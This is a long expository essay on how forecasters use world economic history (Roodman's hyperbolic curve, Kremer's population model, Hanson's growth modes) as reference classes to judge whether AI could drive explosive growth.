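# Choosing reference classes from world history for transformative AI forecasts

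## Reference classes and the growth forecast at issue

The world economy grows by about 3% a year. Published forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several of them. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread use of AI could raise yearly world output by 7% over ten years, or less than one extra percentage point of growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

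Nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do most of the work, so people on every side of this argument turn to history. Some point to the long acceleration of the world economy since farming began, others to the Industrial Revolution, and others to the two centuries of fairly steady growth that followed it. Each group is choosing a reference class, and that choice strongly affects its forecast. A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case.

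### How forecasting from a reference class works

The method comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) separated two kinds of information about an uncertain quantity. An editor guessing the sales of a new novel knows things about this book (its author, style and plot) and may also know how novels in general sell. People rely on the first kind even when they have little of it, and neglect the second. Later writers call a forecast based on the particulars of the case the inside view and one based on the record of similar cases the outside view, though they disagree about how broadly to apply the second term.

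*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of working on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later.

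Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a routine for the British government. For roads, he compared final costs with estimates in 172 completed projects. In 80% of them, the overrun was no more than 32%, so a department that will accept one chance in five of overspending adds 32% to its estimate. Rail projects had larger overruns, and the same risk of overspending requires adding 57%. In 2004, consultants reviewing plans for an Edinburgh tram line found that its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Adding 57% instead gives about £400 million, and doing so didn't require anyone to foresee what would go wrong with the tram.

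Knowledge of the particular case still has a place. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 (guesses are worthless) to 1 (guesses are perfect). If the editor expects 12,000 sales, similar books average 4,000 and ρ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800. The less predictable the field, the closer the corrected forecast is to the class average. For growth over a century, there is hardly any track record for estimating ρ and no strong reason to think it is high, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which class supplies the average.

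The method has a decent record in forecasting infrastructure costs. Britain made it compulsory for major projects in 2003, and Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared results before and after. The average overrun was 38% across 50 earlier public projects and 5% across 39 large transport projects approved after the change. Some of that fall reflects bigger budgets, which the method is meant to produce, and Park counted only completed projects. Individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method got the average about right but was much less informative about any single project. This matters less to a finance ministry with dozens of roads, where errors can offset one another, than to a forecaster with only one world economy.

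*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and reports generally favourable but mixed results. In one Danish case study, the method did not improve accuracy. Another study, of a construction project, found that it outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

Roads suit the method because they are numerous, similar and finished, and one road's overrun does little to cause another's. World economic history meets none of these conditions. It contains perhaps two transitions of the size at issue. The countries that industrialised after Britain borrowed British machines and methods, so they are not independent cases. The industrial era is also still under way, so its final outcome is unknown.

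Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on the distribution of outcomes. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and world growth of 30% a year would be one. The general defence of the outside view is that a forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptional case will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. That is a good reason for caution when a publisher is judging hundreds of manuscripts, but a weaker one when there is a single case and missing it would have very serious consequences.

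The closest parallel in the project literature is probably the fusion power plant. Nobody has built one, so forecasters have no past fusion plants to use as a reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. AI forecasters do much the same when they compare AI to the steam engine or the plough, and they disagree about these comparisons.

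### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners. The two classes have different death rates, and if an insurer has no records on people who are both, it is unclear which rate to apply to her. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem arise not only for theories that treat probability as a frequency, but also for those that treat it as a degree of belief, a logical relation or a physical tendency. Switching to another theory of probability is therefore not an easy way to avoid the problem.

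Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a new book could be grouped with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hardback novels generally. The widest class gives the best statistics but the loosest comparison. An insurer can test its choice of class against thousands of later deaths, but a forecast for the twenty-first century can be tested against only one outcome.

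Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) shows how widely starting estimates vary with the reference class. If the reference class is all centuries, the chance that this one is the most important in human history starts at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Based on how long people have been trying to build AI and how much effort they have put in, the chance of AI with roughly human-level general abilities by 2100 starts at about 20%. If the past acceleration of world output continues, growth passes 30% a year between 2043 and 2065. These estimates differ partly because they concern slightly different events. All three are starting points chosen before looking at the details of AI, and a person who calls rapid change "too wild" has usually picked one of them without saying so.

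### What would count as explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which produced much of the literature on this question while deciding how to divide its money between causes. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, stresses that this is a high bar, since the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger, on six measures of human well-being and power, than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a much smaller change.

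The definition is still loose because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. Economists therefore often use a number. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate.

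A growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double at that rate. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). At low rates, dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.01 |
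| 3% | about 23 years | 1.34 |
| 10% | about 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fits a single accelerating curve to gross world product. Roodman notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

GWP growth is an imperfect measure of how transformative AI is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligent machine kills everyone. Such an AI would be transformative on any definition, but GWP statistics would never show a boom.

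The choice between total output and output per person also matters. The growth rate of GWP is approximately the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of GWP per person. Growth in total output has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years. But output per person in the United States, which has long been at or near the technological frontier, has grown at a remarkably steady pace, about 1.7% a year since 1820 by Roodman's figures. Davidson observes that the case for explosive growth rests mainly on the first series and the case for business as usual on the second. People who accept the same data can therefore reach different forecasts by extrapolating different series.

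### The Malthusian economy

For most of history, total output grew much more than output per person, and the usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs most gains in output, so income per person stays low. For example, a better plough raises the harvest, so families eat better, more children survive, and the population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, each worker then has less of it to farm, and income per person gradually falls back towards its old level.

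A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let output be Y = A × N^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where A is the level of technique, N is the fixed supply of land and L is the number of people. (The exponents are only for illustration.) Output per person is then A × (N/L)^(1/3). Suppose technique improves by 10%. Income per person rises by 10% at first, then returns to its starting point once the population has grown by 33%, since 1.1³ is about 1.33. Total output has then also risen by 33%.

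Estimates of ancient output rely heavily on estimates of population, because no government in the year 1000 measured its national product. Historians have at least some evidence of how many people there were, and if income per person hardly changed, total output is close to population multiplied by a low, nearly constant income. Roodman warns that certainty about both numbers fades quickly as one goes back in time. This method can also miss a society that grew richer for a few centuries and then poorer again, unless whoever built the output series had separate evidence of the rise.

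The best-known explanation of the long acceleration also relies on the Malthusian link. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Much of the interest in AI as a cause of growth comes from the idea that higher output could again lead to more workers, this time in the form of computers.

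### Two questions that people run together

"How likely is explosive growth by 2100?" is a different question from "How likely is explosive growth if AI can do most human work?" The first is unconditional and the second conditional. If explosive growth has no other plausible cause, they are linked by a product:

P(explosive growth by 2100) ≈ P(AI can do most human work in time) × P(explosive growth, given such AI)

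Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of such AI being developed, but only a 20% chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Another puts these probabilities at 25% and 70%. Both estimate the chance of AI-driven explosive growth at about 18%, but they disagree widely about how likely each step is. News of faster progress in AI should raise the second forecaster's estimate a lot and barely change the first's.

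Definitions and surveys can both obscure the difference between the conditional and unconditional questions. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year, and put the chance of it by 2100 at about 80%. The answer to the conditional question is part of that definition. Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century but said nothing about advanced AI or the longer record. The experts' answers count against explosive growth on the unconditional question, but they don't show what growth the experts would expect in an economy full of capable machines.

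*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) addresses the conditional question, and one of its calculations shows why full automation does not settle it. If AI could only ever add nine times the existing input to each task it took over, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in under nine years, so growth could be explosive but brief. By the same paper's estimate, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so the result depends on how fast hardware multiplies as well as on how capable the software is.

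Extrapolating a curve fitted to past GWP gives a date for explosive growth without any reference to AI, so it helps answer the unconditional question. Studying what set off growth in eighteenth-century Britain helps mostly with the conditional question, because it can suggest whether AI would provide the same trigger.

Forecasters draw three kinds of answers from history. Some see one long acceleration, in which growth has tended to speed up as the world economy has grown and may well do so again. Others see long eras of fairly even growth separated by a few abrupt changes, and ask whether AI will start a new era. The rest take the steady growth of the modern period as their guide and expect AI to continue that trend, much as electricity and computers did.

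## History as one accelerating process

The case for treating all growth since farming began as one process goes back to 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their curve rose to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date presumably chosen as a joke. When that day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

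The curve fit well, matching two dozen estimates spread over nearly 2,000 years with a typical error of about 7%. The trend had also pointed to roughly the same period for a long time. The three engineers calculated that Charlemagne, using only the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

World population was still slightly above the 1960 curve in 1987, when Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve gives about 4.7 billion people for that year, and there were about 5 billion. But population was growing by only about 1.7% a year, and it needed to grow by about 2.5% to stay on the curve. By 2000 the curve was nearly a billion too high, and by 2019 it gave more than 23 billion people when there were actually 7.6 billion. A quantity can stay near a curve like this for a couple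 of decades after its acceleration has stopped, so growth rates are a better early test than levels of whether the curve still holds.

### How growth can reach infinity at a finite date

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate is constant. The 1960 curve belongs to a different family, in which the growth rate rises with size. If y is the size of the population or the economy,

growth rate = s × y^B

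Here s is a constant and B, the scale effect, is the exponent that determines how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate. Any B above zero gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The date follows in a few lines. The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so the yearly change is s × y^(1+B). Now follow y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule it changes by −B × s a year, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line, and at the moment it reaches zero, y is infinite. The time this takes is the starting value of y^(−B) divided by B × s. Writing g for today's growth rate, s × y^B, turns that into

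years to infinity = 1 ÷ (B × g)

In a hyperbolic growth model, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B, which Roodman estimates at 0.55 for world output. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 3% a year, output in the model would become infinite in 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61, years.

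| Doubling of output | Years it takes | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 4.4% |
| Second | 13 | 6.4% |
| Third | 9 | 9.4% |
| Fourth | 6 | 13.8% |
| Fifth | 4 | 20.2% |
| Sixth | 3 | 29.5% |

Growth becomes explosive, meaning 30% a year, after about 55 years. The infinitely many doublings that remain all fit into the last six years. Most of the interesting part of the forecast therefore comes before the physically impossible part, and for most purposes it matters little if the curve breaks down a year or two before the end.

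### More people, more ideas

Many curves can fit a few dozen points, so a good fit is more convincing when there is a reason to expect that shape. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) provides one. It combines the Malthusian premise that technology limits population with the argument, made by the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, that more people means more potential inventors. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a world of 200 million people will produce twice as many new ideas as a world of 100 million, and everyone can use all of them.

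The model has three steps. First, the number of people (p) adjusts to technique as in any Malthusian economy. If labour's exponent in production is α, a 1% improvement in technique ends up supporting about 1/(1 − α)% more people. Second, technique improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, h × p, where h stands for inventiveness per person. Third, putting these together,

population growth rate = h × p ÷ (1 − α)

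The growth rate is proportional to population, so B equals 1, which is almost exactly the exponent the three engineers had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer's prediction that larger populations bring faster growth applies to the world as a whole, or to regions with no contact at all. It doesn't apply to individual countries that can borrow technology from each other. Belgium had far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because Belgians could use techniques invented anywhere.

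The idea that population grows faster as it gets larger fits the world population estimates that Kremer used fairly well. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and it reached about 2% in the 1960s. Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Kremer's direct estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the observations and whether he included the years after 1960.

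Kremer gives a good argument against the simplest rival explanation, in which technology speeds up its own growth regardless of population size. To reproduce the population record, each doubling of technology would have to make technology grow about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate showed no such increase. Kremer concedes that a more complicated explanation, in which the feedback was strong until recently and then weakened, would also fit.

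Researchers disagree about how much the early figures can support these claims. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little support in them for a hyperbolic trend. Kremer's best answer to such doubts is a second test that doesn't use growth rates.

### Regions that the rising sea cut off

When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges that had joined the continents. People in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania lost nearly all contact with the Old World and with one another. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and, on Kremer's account, should have progressed faster. European voyages restored contact from about 1500, so the regions' progress can be compared at that date.

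| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

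Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of four regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

These odds are weaker evidence than they look, because they assume that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. A larger landmass probably also has more plants and animals worth domesticating and a wider range of climates, and either could produce the same ranking. Four or five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The density figures also don't settle which place ranks last, since the range for Tasmania overlaps the figure for Australia.

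Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He assumed that all four regions started at the same density and chose a value for inventiveness that made the model match the Old World's actual density. The model gave 0.034 people per square kilometre for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both close to the actual figures. For the Americas it gave 0.056, about a sixth of the actual figure. The value he chose for inventiveness was also about six times the one implied by his regressions on world population. Kremer suggests several reasons, including that ideas spread slowly within a region as large as the Old World and that the figures for 10,000 BC may be too low.

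So the isolated regions are decent evidence that size matters over thousands of years, but they are of little help in estimating how much. This is a problem for forecasting because the date of the explosion depends directly on B.

### World output with chance built in

Population is only a stand-in for the economy, and it has stopped accelerating, so Roodman applied the idea to gross world product. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars.

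Roodman's main technical addition was chance. Von Foerster's curve is a single smooth path. But a plague that kills a third of Europe doesn't just lower output for a few years. If growth depends on size, the smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards, and every later event arrives late. To allow for this, Roodman borrowed a kind of mathematics that economists use to price stock options:

change in Y = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

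The first bracket repeats the hyperbolic equation and adds a term, δ, for the gradual loss of what has been built up. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets its typical size.

Fitting the equation to the series gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth, in which size has no effect on the growth rate, fits far worse. Starting from 2019 output, the fitted model has about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never reaching infinity, and the median date for reaching it is 2047, give or take 16 years.

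The first number matters little, because it is a probability calculated on the assumption that the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69. The second number needs explaining, because the simple formula gave 61 years, or about 2080 counting from 2019.

The difference comes mainly from the growth rate. The formula used the actual rate, about 3%, whereas the fitted model starts only from the size of the economy, not its recent growth. For an economy of $73.6 trillion, Roodman's estimates of s and B imply growth of about 7% a year. Putting 7% into the formula gives about 26 years, and the random shocks account for most of the remaining difference from 2047. The 2047 forecast therefore assumes that world growth more than doubles almost immediately, returning to its old relationship with the size of the economy. Anyone who accepts the curve's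 shape but starts from today's growth rate should expect the explosion about three decades later.

The date also moves with fairly innocent choices about the data.

| Observations used | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
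| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first row. All four dates fall within this century, which is probably the more useful result. Errors in the oldest figures seem to matter less. When Roodman raised or lowered those figures by a factor of about 2.7, with smaller changes for later centuries, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, so the test doesn't cover errors that differ from one century to the next.

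Forecasters who treat history as one process still have to decide when it began, because the start date affects the estimated chance that take-off would ever happen. With a start in 10,000 BCE, the equation makes eventual take-off almost certain. With yearly data and a start a million years ago, the same equation gives our ancestors a 98% chance of never taking off. One explanation is that they were lucky, and that only a world where take-off happened would contain anyone to fit the curve. The other, which seems more likely, is that the equation needs different constants for the periods before and after people had language.

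### How much the timing depends on luck

Because the model includes chance, it can produce different histories from the same starting point. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes twenty simulated histories that all began with the output of 10,000 BCE and soon diverged. One exploded before 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527 CE, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

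On this view, the industrial take-off was always likely, but its date depended largely on chance. A few early inventions or one fewer plague could have moved it by millennia. The forecast from 2019 has a much narrower range only because, under the model, an economy of today's size should already be growing fast, which leaves little time for chance events to change the date.

The same method can test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. The observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations.

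A single result at the 95th percentile is not very remarkable, but a run of three high results followed by a run of low ones is harder to dismiss, because the errors in a correct model should be scattered. Roodman accepts this and says that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with what came before.

A long comment published under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the single class survives this objection. The main alternative, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, is a series of separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate. It has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly where the data are best, because growth since 1500 has climbed over several centuries rather than jumping from one steady rate to another. According to the comment, people believe in separate revolutions mostly because of guesswork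 about the distant past, yet they reject the same kind of guesswork when someone uses it to support a smooth curve.

The last point is fair. The argument from simplicity is weaker than it sounds, because the smooth curve has failed to predict growth since the 1970s. Explaining that failure requires some addition to the curve, and it is then no longer obvious which account is simpler.

### Why economic theory does not rule the curve out

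Most economists' models of growth settle to a steady rate rather than accelerating, but Roodman points out that the steady rate is usually an assumption. In the standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy can change. If those rates depend on output instead, as they surely do over thousands of years, the steady rate disappears.

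Growth can accelerate even if people save a constant share of output. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation.

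Evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth. A given amount of research produces less progress, but a growing economy can fund more research. In Roodman's illustrative model, explosive growth would still be possible even if the difficulty rose about three times as steeply as recent American data suggest. However, this result depends on every input, including population, responding to output.

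### The slowdown since the 1960s

The most serious objection is that growth stopped accelerating about sixty years ago. The table compares average growth in each decade of Roodman's series with the rate the fitted equation gives, ignoring random variation, for an economy of the same size as at the start of that decade.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
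| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Growth was far above the curve during the post-war boom, so some slowing afterwards was to be expected. But growth fell below the curve in the 1980s, and the gap has mostly widened since. As a result, the predicted date of the explosion has moved later. Roodman's median date was 2031 when he stopped the series in 2000 and 2047 when he used data to 2019, so the explosion came only three years closer in 19 years.

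The usual reply is that growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children, so rising output no longer led to more people and, through them, more ideas. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Something like this explanation follows from Kremer's own model, so it is not ad hoc. Population can grow only as fast as people can have children, but technology has no such limit. As technological progress accelerates, population growth eventually falls behind and income per person rises. At low incomes, richer families have more surviving children, but at high incomes parents' time becomes more valuable, education matters more, and births fall. Kremer's model therefore predicts both the long acceleration of population growth and its end.

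The figures partly support this account. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, yearly growth in world output fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Slower population growth accounts directly for a little over half of that fall, and slower growth in output per person for the rest. The United States fits the account less well. Its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at about the same pace. If growth in ideas depended simply on growth in the number of people, income growth should have slowed there long ago.

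AI could restore the loop if machines did the work of researchers, since a richer economy can build more computers. Building a data centre takes much less time than raising and educating a child, so the new loop could run faster than the old one. The acceleration would then resume for the same reason it first occurred.

This argument is coherent, and it is the main reason to take the hyperbolic curve seriously today. But if the loop has been broken since the 1960s, the record from 10,000 BCE gives no information about when machines will repair it, and the date of 2047 no longer has a basis. The remaining claim is that growth should accelerate again if AI can replace people in producing ideas, and the date for that has to come from forecasts of AI.

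Someone who believes the trend is unbroken can answer that no one in ancient times could have predicted when the printing press would arrive, and the trend continued anyway. Roodman similarly notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though he thinks it is hard to know whether the present one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. But relying on these precedents means assuming that some invention will always arrive in time, and the curve itself gives no reason why it should.

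### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman does not believe the model's prediction that output will become infinite, and treats it as a sign that the model leaves something out as growth speeds up. The model assumes that every improvement reaches the whole world at once, but real inventions take time to spread. Correcting this removes the infinity but still allows output to become enormous. The model also keeps the shares of output going to investment fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour during an economic explosion.

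Of the factors left out of the model, natural resources have the largest effect. Roodman added a stock of them to a simulated economy, where production used them up and sunlight slowly replenished them. At first the extra resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then, as output shot up, the resources ran out and output collapsed to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this outcome is unrealistic. He ran the simulation to show that an economy can accelerate in the way the historical record suggests without output ever becoming infinite, so the absurd prediction of infinite output is not a reason to reject every model of this kind.

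Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It might grow explosively, most plausibly through AI, or it might collapse, or do some of each. Explosive growth has more support, because it comes from a curve fitted to 12,000 years of estimates, though rough ones. The collapse comes from a simulation in which Roodman chose the rate of depletion himself, and it is not based on any past fall in world output of that size. A forecast of instability is also much harder to prove wrong than a specific date such as 2047. But it conflicts with the common assumption that growth will stay near 3% or decline slowly, and anyone who assumes this needs a reason to think that the last two centuries are a better guide than the hundred centuries before them.

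## History as a few abrupt changes in growth

Histories of the world economy usually divide it into a few eras. People hunted and gathered for most of the human past, farmed for several thousand years, and built an industrial economy within two or three centuries. If each era had its own typical growth rate, a chart of growth rates over time looks like a staircase. Some forecasters who accept this picture expect another step, while others think the Industrial Revolution was a single change that gives no reason to expect another.

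### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) seems to be the first formal attempt to fit a series of abrupt changes in growth to historical data. Hanson took estimates of world product that the economist Brad De Long had built from population figures, and replaced those for the earliest periods with newer estimates based largely on genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

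A growth mode is a long period with one typical growth rate. In Hanson's simplest version, world product is a sum of terms, each with its own starting size (a) and doubling time (d):

world product = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Every term is present from the beginning, but the fast-growing ones start too small to notice. A fast term eventually overtakes the slower ones, and the economy's growth rate then rises to match that term's.

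Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. But one of them, which doubled every 58 years and became the largest in 1730, matched no familiar era and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. Hanson's preferred version drops this term and gives each transition a parameter c that sets how gradual it is, combining two modes x and y as (x^c + y^c)^(1/c). When c is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When c is very large, the bigger mode takes over at once, and when c is close to zero, the two growth rates blend over a long time.

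In the best fit, c is 2.4 for the change to farming, a fairly sharp transition, and 0.094 for the change to industry, a very slow one. Hanson suggests that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas farms and factories helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
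| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | at least 9.2 by 2000 |

The top row measures the brain size of the largest-brained animals, not output. Hanson included it because brain growth seemed the most relevant trend before the human population began to spread.

Industry has a late date in the model because the transition to it is slow. World product was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in the model that rate is a blend of farming and a much faster mode that is still taking over. Hanson's later essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* again described the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

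Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not begin earlier is scale. A new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technique, or larger economies may make more attempts at finding one. The new mode would then start in a small part of the old economy. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double.

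In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI could cause an abrupt change in growth. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to world growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 a year or two later.

### Dating the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows before a transition and how much growth then speeds up. He has too few cases to estimate a distribution, so he treats each past value as one possible future value.

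The speed of the next mode is easier to calculate. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67 million-fold in a year. The four-term version gives doubling times ranging from under three weeks to four years. Only the four-year figure, which means growth of about 19% a year, is too slow to count as explosive.

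These forecasts changed as Hanson revised the model. His short announcement of the work, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version mentions a doubling time measured in days, though Hanson adds that the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

Hanson dates the transition by asking when the industrial mode will have produced as many doublings as an earlier mode did. His data ended in 2000, so his dates need updating for later growth. In Roodman's series, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. It grew an average of 2.65% a year from 2015 to 2022, according to World Bank data quoted in a discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. If that pace held from 2019 to 2026, world product is now about 2.4 times its 2000 level, an increase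 of 1.26 doublings.

The last column of the next table subtracts those 1.26 doublings from the number still needed in 2000 under Hanson's model, and assumes growth of 3% a year from now on.

| Version | Mode used for comparison | Hanson's date | Updated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four terms | 58-year mode | 1963 | passed |
| Four terms | Farming | 2032 | about 2046 |
| Four terms | Hunting | 2066 | about 2100 |
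| Four terms | Animal brains | 2162 | about 2250 |
| Preferred | Farming | 1976 | passed |
| Preferred | Hunting | 1996 | passed |
| Preferred | Animal brains | 2072 | about 2155 |

In the preferred version, the industrial mode has produced about 10.4 doublings, more than hunting or farming did. The only predicted date still in the future comes from the growth of animal brains, which has the weakest connection to economic output. The two missed dates could mean that a transition is overdue or that modes don't last for a similar number of doublings, and two cases are too few to tell which.

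Hanson also tried counting only the doublings a mode produces after it becomes dominant, which gave dates of 2067, 2075 and 2120. Those dates depend on world product having doubled every 6.3 years since 2020, or grown by 11.6% a year, but it has grown far more slowly.

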